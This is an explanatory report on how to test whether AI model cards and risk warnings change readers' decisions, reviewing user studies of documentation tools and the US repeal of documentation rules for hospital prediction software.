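Reading time is hard to interpret, whether it rises or falls, because a good warning may slow people down. People can also make better decisions without working faster, so a trial that measures only efficiency can miss a tool's benefit. *Applying empirical software engineering to software architecture* (2017) describes an experiment in which written reasons for earlier design choices helped 50 master's students make better decisions but did not appear to make them more efficient.

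It is best to measure several levels in the same study, so that the results show where a tool fails. *Impact of a Treatment Guide on Intravenous Fluids* did this for a Danish guide for hospital doctors. About 80% of the clinicians who received the guide read it, 71% of its readers found it useful, and a third reported changing their prescribing. The sample was only 22 people, and the changes were self-reported rather than observed. Still, the pattern suggests that the guide's wording is a smaller problem than what happens after people read it.

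Incidents are the outcome that matters most, but counts of incident reports are a poor measure of them. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has to evaluate the letters and guides that warn doctors about a medicine's risks, and its methods apply well to AI documentation. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module XVI Addendum II* (2024) points out that a warning can increase reports of a side effect by making people more alert to it, and that reports often decline once a side effect is well known. A random sample of signed summaries is a better measure than report counts.

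### Laboratory comparisons

In a laboratory comparison, researchers give volunteers different documents and the same task. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test a program that drafts risk reports from existing model cards and records of AI incidents. The researchers asked 115 developers, designers and media professionals to choose between two AI models, first from short descriptions and then again after reading about the risks. Each person did this twice, once with the risk sections of the original model cards and once with the program's reports, in random order. Comparing each participant with themselves requires fewer people than comparing separate groups.

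Three of the researchers scored the participants' written explanations by counting risks and mitigations and rating the argument. The researchers had deliberately picked pairs of models with no right answer, so they could measure how participants argued but not whether participants chose well. Many participants became less confident after reading about the risks, which could mean they were more careful or just more confused. A task with a right answer would help distinguish the two.

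In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) compared a short card with a full report by asking 235 people to write an email for or against a proposed AI system. Writing an email is closer to real work than taking a quiz, although the system didn't affect the participants afterwards.

Laboratory studies can show that one document helps attentive readers more than another. Their main weakness is that paid volunteers read what researchers hand them, while a doctor at the end of a shift may not. Even small features of the set-up can affect the results. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that asking participants to think aloud made them try harder. Graders can also favour the document they expect to do better, so they shouldn't know which one each participant used.

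### Planted-defect tests

In a planted-defect test, researchers put a known hazard in the material and count how many readers deal with it. Because the hazard is known, the test has a right answer, which many laboratory tasks lack.

In the first experiment of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, and most had a statistical model to help them. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. Everyone who had a model saw the same predictions, so any difference between groups in how much they corrected the errors came from how the researchers presented the model. Participants who could see the model's internal workings corrected the errors less than those who could not.

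In a later experiment, an on-screen message pointed out the unusual apartments to some participants, and among them the difference essentially disappeared. Instructions that hint at where to look can spoil a planted-defect test in the same way, because researchers end up measuring the effect of the hint instead of the tool.

The hospital could run a small version of this test, in which the informatics team writes 20 fictional patient records, removes the mention of a stopped blood thinner from six of the resulting drafts, and asks doctors to sign or correct all 20 drafts. Half the doctors see the old warning that the tool "may generate inaccurate content", and half see the new one about records over 20 pages. The 14 sound drafts are needed to identify doctors who reject everything, since they would also catch all six defects. Two of the six defective drafts should come from short records,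 to check whether the new warning makes doctors careless about those.

Doctors who know they are taking part in a test will probably check for errors more carefully than usual. This affects both groups, so the comparison is still useful, but the hospital shouldn't use the detection rate to predict what share of errors doctors would catch on the wards. It also shouldn't plant errors in real patients' summaries to get a better prediction.

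### Studies with real deployers

A host with thousands of customers can run a randomised trial. It sends a new kind of change notice to a random selection of customers, then checks its logs to see who returns to an earlier version or sends a burst of test requests. A randomised trial is the best way to show that the notice caused a change in behaviour, because random selection should mostly even out other differences between the groups.

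Hiding a known danger from half of the customers would be wrong, so the trial gives everyone the warning and compares two ways of presenting it. The comparison is weaker if customers forward the new notice to people in the other group. It can also fail if more customers drop out of one group than the other.

A staggered roll-out gives everyone the new tool, but in a random order. The hospital group could add the new warning at one hospital a month and compare hospitals that have it with those still waiting. The comparison has to be within the same month. Otherwise, any general improvement over the half-year will look like an effect of the warning, because more hospitals have it in the later months. With only six hospitals, one enthusiastic head of department could also account for the whole result.

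A before-and-after study is the cheapest design and the easiest to misread. For example, doctors might check 40%, 43%, 46% and 49% of long records against the medication chart in the four months before a new warning, and 52%, 55%, 58% and 61% in the four months after. The average rises by 12 percentage points, from 44.5% to 56.5%, but the share was already rising by three points a month before the warning and continued at the same rate. EMA warns that comparing one point before with one point after ignores such trends. It recommends a time series with enough measurements on both sides, preferably alongside a comparison group that didn't get the warning.

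The model may also change during the study. Abraham and Bucknall found that the model behind DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" name went through ten documented releases in 19 months, about one every two months. A four-month before-and-after study would probably include at least one such change, and researchers could easily mistake its effects for those of the new document. They should use a fixed snapshot of the model if possible, and otherwise log the version. A randomised trial is less vulnerable because a change in the model normally reaches both groups at once.

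### A trial worked in full

Suppose a developer discovers that its model drops items from long documents when a later entry cancels an earlier one. The right safeguard is to automatically compare each output with a list in the source, such as the medication chart. The developer's existing model card reports the fault in a section on long-document tests. A new version puts it on the first page, with the error rate and the recommended safeguard. Researchers recruit people who each run a tool built on the model, give half of them the existing card and half the new one, and inspect the tools eight weeks later.

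They expect 30% of people with the old card to have added the safeguard, and 45% of people with the new one. They accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference if the cards work equally well (the significance level), and they want an 80% chance of detecting the expected rise if it is real (the power). The number of people needed in each group is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

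Here p₁ and p₂ are the two expected shares. The z values come from the normal distribution, with z₁ = 1.96 for a two-sided test at 5% significance and z₂ = 0.84 for 80% power. The part in square brackets reflects how much the shares would vary by chance.

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.15² = 7.84 × 0.4575 / 0.0225 ≈ 160

This assumes that everyone decides independently, but people who build AI tools usually work in teams. Berman and colleagues criticise evaluations that study individuals in isolation, since someone may find a document easy to use in a test but then fail to get a manager's support to act on it. Colleagues would also show each other their cards. The researchers should therefore give everyone in a team the same card.

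Members of a team tend to make similar choices, so ten people from one team provide less information than ten strangers. The intra-team correlation measures this similarity, from 0 (colleagues are no more alike than strangers) to 1 (they all do the same thing). With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.05, the researchers have to multiply the sample by a "design effect":

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45

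Each group now needs 160 × 1.45 = 232 people. Since 23 teams would provide only 230, the trial needs 24 teams per group, or 480 people in all. The correlation is a guess until somebody measures it, and if it were 0.2, each group would need 45 teams. No hospital group has that many, so the developer or a large host would have to run the trial or help outside researchers reach its customers.

Suppose the trial goes as planned, and 72 of 240 people with the old card add the safeguard, compared with 108 of 240 with the new one. After accounting for the grouping of people in teams, the true improvement could plausibly be from about 5 to 25 percentage points. This would be good evidence that the new card leads more people to add the safeguard, but it wouldn't show how many patients benefit.

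A trial that measured harm directly would have to be far larger. If 2% of the hospital's drafts are faulty and doctors correct nine out of ten of those, 0.2% of signed summaries lack something important. By the same formula, the trial would need about 23,500 summaries in each group to detect a fall to 0.1%, without any allowance for teams. Reviewing the summaries from both groups at 15 minutes each would take almost 12,000 hours. For most trials, the adoption of a safeguard is the strongest outcome researchers can practically measure. They can then test separately whether the safeguard catches errors.

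### How a trial can fail

Both good and disappointing results can be misleading about the document's quality, so researchers can look for signs of the most likely problems.

| Failure | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Few people open the document | A low opening rate in the logs | Put the warning where people already work |
| Readers already knew | High scores on a test before they read it | Choose a hazard that is news to them |
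| False reassurance | Confidence rises, but readers find fewer planted defects | Plant some defects that the document doesn't mention |
| Developers write to the measure | Scores rise on familiar test questions but not on new ones | Change the questions and keep some secret |
| Volunteers are unusually keen | Most of the people invited decline | Invite people at random and report who declined |

Low opening rates greatly increase the number of people a trial needs. If only half of the people in the new-card group open the card, and the rest behave as if they had the old one, the expected share with the safeguard falls from 45% to 37.5%. The trial would then need about 620 people per group instead of 160, or 90 teams after the design effect. The main analysis should keep everyone in their randomly assigned group, including those who never opened the card, because people who open documents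 are probably more careful to begin with.

Readers can also praise a document that has taught them nothing, so a satisfaction survey alone can make it look like a success. *Process evaluation of the data-driven quality improvement in primary care (DQIP) trial* found that family doctors valued written advice on high-risk prescribing but didn't regard its messages as new or refer to it while treating patients.

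The wording of a survey can hide the same problem. EMA advises against leading questions, such as asking doctors whether they know that a medicine is unsuitable for a disease, because the question gives away the answer. The hospital could show doctors five records and ask which summaries they would check, and how. It shouldn't ask them whether they know that the tool drops medicines from long records.

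Developers are likely to tailor their documentation to the test once a good score benefits them. If regulators rewarded cards whose readers passed a standard quiz, a developer could put the answers on the first page and neglect everything else. Testers can make this harder by keeping some planted hazards secret, as they can in tests of the models themselves. Outside researchers who send test cases to a live model could breach the developer's terms, so Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith benchmarking.

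### What to fix in advance and publish

Before seeing the results, researchers should decide how they will judge the tool. In the worked example, they would register both cards, the main outcome, a definition of the right safeguard, the date of the inspection, the number of teams, and the rule for people who never open the card. They should also state the smallest improvement that would justify adopting the new card. Otherwise they could present a rise from 30% to 34% as either a success or a failure.

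The European Medicines Agency wants researchers to register studies of its risk warnings in a public catalogue beforehand and to report thresholds for success set in advance. But *A review of studies evaluating the effectiveness of risk minimisation measures* found that most of the European studies it covered had not set a threshold.

Registration also makes surprising results easier to believe. Before the apartment experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues registered their plans and stated that they were not predicting which group would correct more of the model's mistakes. Readers can therefore check that they didn't invent a hypothesis afterwards to fit the result.

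Afterwards, the researchers should publish both versions of the document, the model versions in use, how many people declined, dropped out or never opened the card, and the results for every outcome they measured. They should publish even if the new card made no difference, because another developer may be about to spend money on the same idea. They can withhold the planted defects while other trials are still using them. Berman and colleagues note that the people who evaluate a tool are often the people who built it, so the researchers should disclose who ran and paid for the trial.

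## What experiments with readers and writers have found

Researchers have tested several new kinds of document on readers, mostly by asking paid participants to read one and then write an email or justify a choice. Other researchers have studied the people who write model cards, and one team added cards to models that people were already downloading.

Most existing model cards say little about risks, so a new design can easily improve on them. Rao and colleagues, who built the RiskRAG program, found that only 14% of the 450,000 model cards on Hugging Face in July 2024 mentioned risks, and that 96% of those had copied the text from a set of 2,672 cards. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found that 17.4% of 32,111 cards had a section on limitations in October 2022. The two teams counted differently, so the drop may not be real, but the number of cards grew about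 fourteenfold with no sign that a larger share covered risks.

### Short cards and full reports

Bogucka and colleagues compared their short impact assessment card with a longer report containing the same information. They recruited 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public chosen to match the US population by age, sex and race. Each person wrote two emails, one about a supermarket checkout that recognises customers' faces and one about cameras that read number plates in the supermarket's car park. They used the card for one email and the report for the other. The developers and compliance experts advised an ethics committee for or against the system. The members of the public wrote to the organisation using it, either to thank it or to ask it to remove the system. The survey blocked pasting, so people had to type their answers.

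Two of the researchers scored every email from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used. They judged the context, the recommendation, the risks, the mitigations and the clarity of the writing. An email got a 1 if it could have been about any AI system and asked for nothing definite. It got a 5 if it was specific to the system, reached a clear verdict, and supported that verdict with varied arguments about risks, data, benefits and mitigations. The two scorers agreed 85% of the time and settled their differences in meetings with the rest of the team.

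| Group | Score with report | Score with card | Time with report | Time with card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

These are large differences. Scores rose by roughly 0.9 to 1.3 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores typically vary from person to person), and the time fell by about a fifth. Members of the public with the card even outscored the developers and compliance experts with the report.

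The scorers didn't know who had used which document, so bias toward their own design probably doesn't explain the result. The scoring scheme might explain part of it. It rewards emails that cover benefits, risks and mitigations, and the card sets these out in labelled sections, so a participant could probably have done well by taking one point from each. There was also no right verdict, so two people could both get a 5 for opposite recommendations. The card clearly helped people build a case from the material in front of them, but the experiment didn't test whether it helped them notice a problem.

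Some participants thought the card left too much out. One developer suspected that "there may be something missing in the big picture". Bogucka and colleagues agree that a card can't replace a detailed report when an organisation has to prove it complies with a rule.

In an earlier study, published in 2023, Vanessa Bracamonte and colleagues tested short and long model cards on people without AI expertise. According to Bogucka and colleagues' summary, readers found the long version harder to understand, but the short version made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. Whether this lower trust is a drawback depends on how much trust the AI deserved, which a questionnaire can't establish.

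These results support the hospital group's plan to give doctors one paragraph and keep the full card for the informatics team. They don't show that a doctor who reads the paragraph will open the medication chart.

### Risk reports and the choice of a model

RiskRAG's reports list a model's risks by use, put the most important first, and match them with mitigations. In the first experiment, Rao and colleagues asked 50 developers, all men working in the US, to consider a language model for a chatbot that would help select job applicants. Each developer read either the risk section of the model's original card or a RiskRAG report, then wrote to a manager asking for approval to use the model. He then rated the document he had read, and read and rated one of the other kind.

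Of the developers, 74% preferred RiskRAG's reports. On a five-point scale, the reports scored 4.08 for offering clear ways to reduce risks, against 3.08 for the original cards, and 4.46 against 3.40 for covering a wide range of risks. The differences in ease of understanding and relevance to hiring were small enough to be due to chance. The comparison was reasonably fair, because the researchers picked models whose original cards had fairly detailed risk sections.

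However, the results include only ratings and preferences, not scores for the emails. The instructions also told everyone to ask for approval, so nobody could reject the model based on what they had read.

The second experiment was closer to a real decision. In it, 115 developers, designers and media professionals chose a model before and after reading about the risks. One pair of models was for describing photographs on web pages, and the other was for turning speech into subtitles.

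With RiskRAG's reports, developers' explanations named more risks (p = 0.04) and more mitigations (p = 0.02), and were better argued (p = 0.01). Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the two documents worked equally well. Designers named more risks and argued better, but didn't name significantly more mitigations. Media professionals also scored higher, but not by enough to rule out chance. The three scorers agreed closely, but the description of their method doesn't mention hiding from them which document each participant had read. Counting risks also favours the document that lists more of them.

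Rao and colleagues' numbers give little support to their conclusion that RiskRAG made people more cautious. After reading, 82% of developers changed their choice with RiskRAG and 76% did with the original cards, a difference of about two people among 38 developers. The fall in confidence was significant among developers and media professionals, but it was not significantly larger with RiskRAG than with the original cards in any of the three groups. Everyone had also just read about a real incident, such as a transcription system that invented violent language during long pauses, which could have lowered their confidence whichever document they had. The written explanations are better evidence of caution, since people who had read RiskRAG's reports discussed testing for bias and training staff.

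Caution is useful only if the risks are real. In a check against existing cards, the program recovered about 75% of the risks that developers had listed, but only about 20% of the risks it retrieved matched one on the card. Rao and colleagues reply that the cards were incomplete, and they judged most of the extra risks relevant when they read the results for ten popular models. A later step removes some irrelevant risks. Still, the program warned that one model could create misleading images, although the model could only describe images. A reader who rejected the model because of that warning would count as careful in this experiment.

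One developer felt that the people who wrote one of the original cards seemed "to pretend like they're conveying actual information". A vague risk section may therefore make readers trust the model's developer somewhat less, as well as failing to inform them.

### Interactive cards

*Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022) tested documentation that lets readers try the model it describes. The example model labeled sentences as positive or negative. Readers could type in sentences, dispute the model's answers, upload their own data, and see how accurate it was on sentences mentioning particular groups of people. The team discussed a mock-up with ten experts, then built a working version and interviewed 20 analysts who used such models at work but had no formal training in machine learning.

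Of the 20 analysts, 18 found the interactive card easier to read and understand than the ordinary one, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. The study had no control group, and all 20 read the ordinary card first and then watched a demonstration of the interactive one, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or the demonstration.

The analysts' misunderstandings are more informative than their preferences. Many struggled to tell from the ordinary card that the model judged sentiment, which is the first thing a deployer needs to know. Much of what helped them on the new card, such as plainer wording, a clearer layout and warnings, wasn't interactive and would work just as well on paper. One of the ten experts first concluded that the model did well for one group, then noticed how few examples that group had and changed their mind. The hospital's warning about long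 records should therefore include the number of records behind the 6.7% omission rate.

Hugging Face's *User Studies* (2022) describes a less favourable reaction. The company showed an interactive card by Nazneen Rajani, one of Crisan's co-authors, to eight people, including engineers, a lawyer and an executive assistant. Most found it overwhelming, and several suggested offering it to advanced readers in addition to a basic card. Crisan's analysts may have coped better because they had an interviewer with them, which a deployer reading a card at work does not.

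### Helping people write cards

Hugging Face also asked its eight respondents which sections of a card were hardest to write. They named the intended uses and the risks and limitations, the sections a deployer most needs. In response, the company supplied default text for the risk section, based on popular cards for similar models. It reports that this led people to create more cards. The default text may also be one reason so many risk sections are identical. Another is that people who modify a model often build on the original's card, as Toma and colleagues note.

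A prompt can instead be designed to make the writer think. For *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) built DocML, an add-on for the notebooks in which data scientists write and test code. It shows the model card beside the code, explains what belongs in each section, links sections to the relevant code, and flags empty sections before the writer exports the card.

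Sixteen data scientists took part in the trial, eight with the tool and eight without. Each had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and complete the card for the one they chose, and another 20 to build a new model and update its card. Three people with the tool and none without it wrote about ethics, for example by noting that the model used race as an input. With so few people, this is weak evidence. Even if the tool made no difference, there would be a 10% chance that all three were in the group that had it.

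The researchers had also put three factual errors in the card, so each group of eight had 24 chances to correct an error. The group with the tool corrected nine and the group without it corrected ten. The tool reminded people which sections to fill in, but it evidently didn't make them better at checking what was already there.

DocML helped people keep their documentation consistent. In the first task, six of the eight people without the tool corrected the card but left the old text in the notebook, so the two didn't match. Only two people with the tool had this problem. This benefit comes from storing the text in one place and doesn't depend on anyone becoming more thoughtful.

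Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory is a poor place to study nudges. They had told both groups about model cards just before the test, so even the people without the tool had received a reminder. A proper test would require following developers for months and checking whether they still noticed the prompts.

Newer tools write the whole model card. Toma and colleagues compared their tool's output with existing cards but did not test it on readers. The generated text was on average very similar to the original, though less so in sections that require judgement, such as caveats and recommendations. Automation therefore seems to help least with the kind of section that Hugging Face's respondents found hardest to write.

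### New cards for models already in use

In Liang and colleagues' survey of Hugging Face, about 43% of models had a card, and these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Cards might attract users, or developers might be more likely to write cards for models that are already popular. To distinguish between these explanations, the team wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee who co-wrote the paper spent an average of 40 minutes on each card.

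The researchers compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. They then subtracted one change from the other:

effect = (change with a new card) − (change without a new card)

The subtraction removes effects shared by all models, such as those of a quiet week. The method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same percentage.

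The team uploaded the new model cards in two batches, a week apart, in November 2022. In the first batch of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2% with the new cards and by 2.4% without them, so the cards made almost no difference. In the second batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads in the comparison group didn't change significantly. Across all 42 models, the average rise was about 12%, nearly all of it from the second batch.

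The small number of models is a more likely reason for the disagreement between the batches than the Thanksgiving holiday, which Liang and colleagues suggest may have hidden an effect in the first batch. A few models that happened to become popular could produce most of a 29% rise. Thanksgiving fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models went through it too. The researchers call for larger randomised studies.

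Even a reliable rise in downloads would not show whether a model card improved safety. Suppose a model has 1,000 downloads a week, and its new card includes a code example and a warning that the model loses track of stopped medicines. If the warning puts off 60 hospitals and the code attracts 350 hobbyists, downloads rise to 1,290. They also rise to 1,290 if 290 more hospitals download the model because the page looks professional, and none of them reads the warning. Patients are safer in the first case but in more danger in the second. A good warning should sometimes reduce downloads, and a study that measured success by downloads would then count it as a failure.

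Parts of a card unrelated to risk may also affect downloads, such as code examples and links, which Wu and colleagues found more often in popular cards. They also read 18 popular cards closely and found explicit sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them, but their word counts aren't enough to tell whether those sections affected downloads.

### What regulators and civil society groups said

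Readers who oversee AI companies want different things from readers who are choosing a model. In *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova (2024) interviewed 19 people who inform AI policy, six from law and regulation and 13 from civil society groups. Sixteen were based in the US. Each chose one kind of document, such as Google's model cards, Microsoft's Transparency Notes or Meta's system cards, and commented on a real example while reading it.

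The participants valued the documents but thought these served companies better than the public. They wanted more information about how people would use a model, since that is where harm occurs. One researcher said of model cards that report how accurately a system recognises faces, "A more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better." This objection is about whether anyone should use the system at all, so better test results wouldn't resolve it.

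Another worry was that companies publish documents for models that make them look good, but not for those that most need outside scrutiny. One reader noticed that Meta's system card for the Instagram feed included only some of the rules for choosing posts, and suspected that the company had picked the harmless ones. Participants also wanted to know who had defined the problem a model was meant to solve, how the company rewarded its developers, and what it paid the people who labelled its data. Few of the experiments with readers tested documents that included such information.

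Several participants doubted that disclosure leads to action. One described a common assumption that "sunlight will fix the problems", and added that writing a harm down might make people stop caring about it. An attorney who read Microsoft's notes on a sentiment detection tool objected that "those limitations are so major and yet the product is being sold". Others felt that the notes' instruction to make sensible choices shifted responsibility onto customers. The hospital's warning is open to the same criticism, because it makes doctors responsible for checking long records when the informatics team could fix how the tool selects notes.

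These are informed opinions. Kawakami and colleagues didn't test whether any of the documents had changed what a company or regulator did, and they chose to focus on concerns, so their account doesn't show how common each view is. They carried out the study at Microsoft, and some people they approached refused to take part in research funded by a technology company. Those who took part may therefore have been friendlier to the industry than most, which makes their criticism more striking.

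### How far the evidence reaches

None of these studies measured harm or checked whether a deployer added a safeguard. On the ranking of outcomes from preference to incidents avoided, the best studies come close to measuring the quality of decisions, but they scored the arguments people gave rather than whether they decided well.

| Study | Who or what it studied | Strongest outcome | Did the task have a right answer? | Researchers' link to what they tested |
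|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogucka and colleagues | 235 people | Quality of a written argument | No | Designed the card |
| Rao and colleagues | 50 people, then 115 | Quality of a written argument | No | Built the program |
| Crisan and colleagues | 10 experts and 20 analysts | What readers reported understanding | No | Designed the card |
| Bhat and colleagues | 16 data scientists | Contents and accuracy of a card | Yes, for three errors | Built the tool |
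| Liang and colleagues | 42 models and 92 for comparison | Downloads | Not applicable | One of them wrote the cards |
| Kawakami and colleagues | 19 people | Opinions | Not applicable | Worked at Microsoft, which published some of the documents |

The new tool made no difference in the only test that had a right answer. That test was very small and studied people who write cards, so it is weak evidence that better documents don't help readers catch errors. But the impressive results all come from tasks that had no right answer.

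The exercises were also hypothetical, and most participants used each document only once. Some participants who preferred the original cards to RiskRAG's reports said it was because the cards were familiar, so the new format might do better with practice, but it could also lose appeal as its novelty wears off.

Teams that test their own designs choose the rival document, the task and the scoring rules, and each choice can favour the design even if the team is unbiased. Some of the studies also share researchers, so they are less independent than a list of them suggests. Three researchers worked on both the impact assessment card and RiskRAG, and Rajani worked on both the interactive card and the download study. A second group testing an existing design with the same materials would add more evidence than another new design from the original team.

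*Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (2025) describes how Fontys ICT, the computing school of a Dutch university, uses model cards to decide which models to offer and shows the cards to people when they choose a model. Its authors hope that seeing the cards repeatedly will teach users to evaluate models, but say they have not yet tested this. The setting would suit a trial well, because the school could record which models people chose before and after a card changed. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) includes a pilot in which practitioners compare documents in three tasks, but it measures only which document they prefer and how demanding the reading feels.

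Rao and colleagues have published their reports and scoring rules, so another team could make the existing experiments much more useful by repeating the subtitling task with two models, one of which is known to invent words during long pauses. The team could ask participants to pick a model for slow, hesitant interviews, then count how many choose the safer one with each document.

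## What has happened when documentation was required or relied on in the field

In January 2025, the US government began requiring documentation for the predictive tools in most hospital software, which was a more realistic test than any of these experiments. It has since decided to drop the requirement without finding out whether it worked.

### Thirty-one facts about each predictive tool

US hospitals keep patients' notes in electronic health record software, which often includes tools that predict, for example, which patients are developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or will soon be back in hospital. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, runs a certification programme for the software. Participation is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on certified products to join Medicare's data-sharing programmes.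 According to a letter from the California Department of Justice (2026), nearly all non-federal acute-care hospitals and about three-quarters of office-based doctors use certified software.

Under a rule called HTI-1, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give its users 31 facts about it. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the end of the rule, these included who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, its performance, and how the developer would monitor it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that the description had to be in plain language, either on the screen or behind a link. Developers also had to manage the risks of the predictive tools they supplied.

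This list is closer to what the hospital group needs than a frontier system card is, because it covers the performance of a finished medical tool. It wouldn't have helped with the discharge tool, though, since the group's own informatics team built it.

On 26 October 2026, ONC finalised another rule, HTI-5, which removes both duties. It takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, so developers still have to comply for now. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that HTI-5 cuts 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revises seven. ONC had proposed to cut 34. It kept the privacy and security criteria it had planned to drop but still removed the AI facts, although Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed their removal.

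### ONC's case for repeal

In a proposal published in the Federal Register (2025) on 29 December 2025, ONC said software developers had told it that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the facts. ONC had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one of them, or that the facts had led anyone to remove a poor algorithm or test one on local patients. It concluded that it had been wrong to assume the information would be valuable to hospitals.

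The expected savings had not appeared either. When ONC adopted the requirements, it estimated they could save up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis treatment alone, because better-informed hospitals would choose more sensitive prediction tools. By December 2025, it had found no research showing that hospitals were evaluating AI any better.

ONC also accepted the developers' complaint that the duties were unfair, since other technology companies sold similar tools without having to meet them, and agreed that the burden was holding back innovation. ONC had a political reason too. President Trump had revoked the Biden administration's AI order, which ONC had cited when it adopted the duties, and had told agencies to reconsider their actions under it.

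Nonalgorithmic reports that the final rule rests on similar reasons, namely that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination. The essay objects that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. In the opening pages of the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC predicts that developers will have more time for hospitals' particular needs and that new competitors will enter the market.

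The government's headline saving of $1.55 billion covers the whole of HTI-5, most of which has nothing to do with AI. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the figure represents $108.1 million a year forever, discounted at 7% (108.1 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 1,544). The $3 billion that ONC once expected from better sepsis care is not directly comparable, because it was an upper estimate for one disease over ten years. Neither figure measures the cost of producing the 31 facts.

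### No evidence of benefit, or evidence of no benefit

When ONC declared its earlier assumption incorrect, it treated a lack of evidence for a benefit as evidence that there was none. To show that there was no benefit, someone would have had to look for one using a method that could have detected it.

Even if the facts were useful, there would probably have been no public evidence of it. Hospitals and developers hold the logs of who opened a page, and purchasing committees don't usually announce that they have rejected a tool. The duty was also less than a year old when ONC published its proposal. AHIMA (2026), the professional association for people who manage health records, made this point in its comments and argued that low reported use might only reflect delays in reporting.

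The number of times a card is opened per alert can also understate its usefulness, depending on who reads it. Several commenters told ONC that the main readers were a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams, who need a card only occasionally. Suppose a sepsis tool raises 20,000 alerts a month, and the five members of a purchasing committee each open its card twice before they sign the contract. That makes ten openings for 240,000 alerts in the first year, or one for every 24,000. The card would look useless by that measure even if it had persuaded the committee to turn down a worse tool.

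The developers' evidence about busy clinicians came from a letter by their trade body, whose members pay to produce the cards. The EHR Association's (2026) statement on the final rule welcomed several of the changes but didn't mention the cards. The developers' claim is believable despite their financial interest. But their software could have counted who opened the cards, and a published count would have been much better evidence than a letter.

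The case for keeping the duties was not much stronger. California's Attorney General wrote that health providers had told his office they wanted understandable information from software suppliers. He also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, in which about 90% of some 150 respondents rated transparency as important, and noted that 36 health systems were using the coalition's model card. This is evidence that people want model cards, but it doesn't show that a card changed a decision.

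An agency can reasonably repeal a costly rule when nobody can show that it helps, particularly after promising billions in savings. California answered that ONC should have tried to improve the cards before abandoning them. Neither side had counted how many decisions the cards had changed, so they disagreed mostly about who should bear the burden of proof.

### What hospitals do when they buy AI

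In August 2022, California's Department of Justice began asking hospitals how they dealt with racial and ethnic bias in commercial decision tools. Many relied on suppliers' assurances that their tools were ethical and unbiased, and generally knew little about how the tools worked. Some had removed race from the data but didn't report checking whether this reduced bias. The Attorney General didn't give the number of hospitals in his letter, and he was using the findings to argue for the cards. Still, his account suggests that hospitals lacked information more than they ignored it.

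*Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) reports similar findings from a national survey. It found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the developer of their record software. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals in better financial condition were more likely to test. The survey dates from 2023, so it provides a baseline but can't show whether the 31 facts made a difference.

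Local tests matter because a supplier's figures may not hold elsewhere. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis tool at the University of Michigan's hospital. The tool missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts on 18% of all hospital stays. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it scored the patient with sepsis higher about 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% the developer had reported. A card that accurately reported the developer's results would still have misled the hospital about how well the tool worked there.

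Cards can be more useful for showing what a tool is designed to predict. California's letter describes an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to pick patients for extra care. It used high past spending as a sign of medical need. Because Black patients had less access to care, less was spent on them, and the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. A card that listed "predicts future cost" could have prompted an expert to ask about this before buying the algorithm, though measuring the bias still required patients' records.

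Buyers also have more reason to read documentation when they are legally responsible for the result. US anti-discrimination law requires health providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use factors such as race, sex or age. The 31 facts included this information, but suppliers will no longer have to provide it after 28 December. Hospitals will still have the duty to look for these tools.

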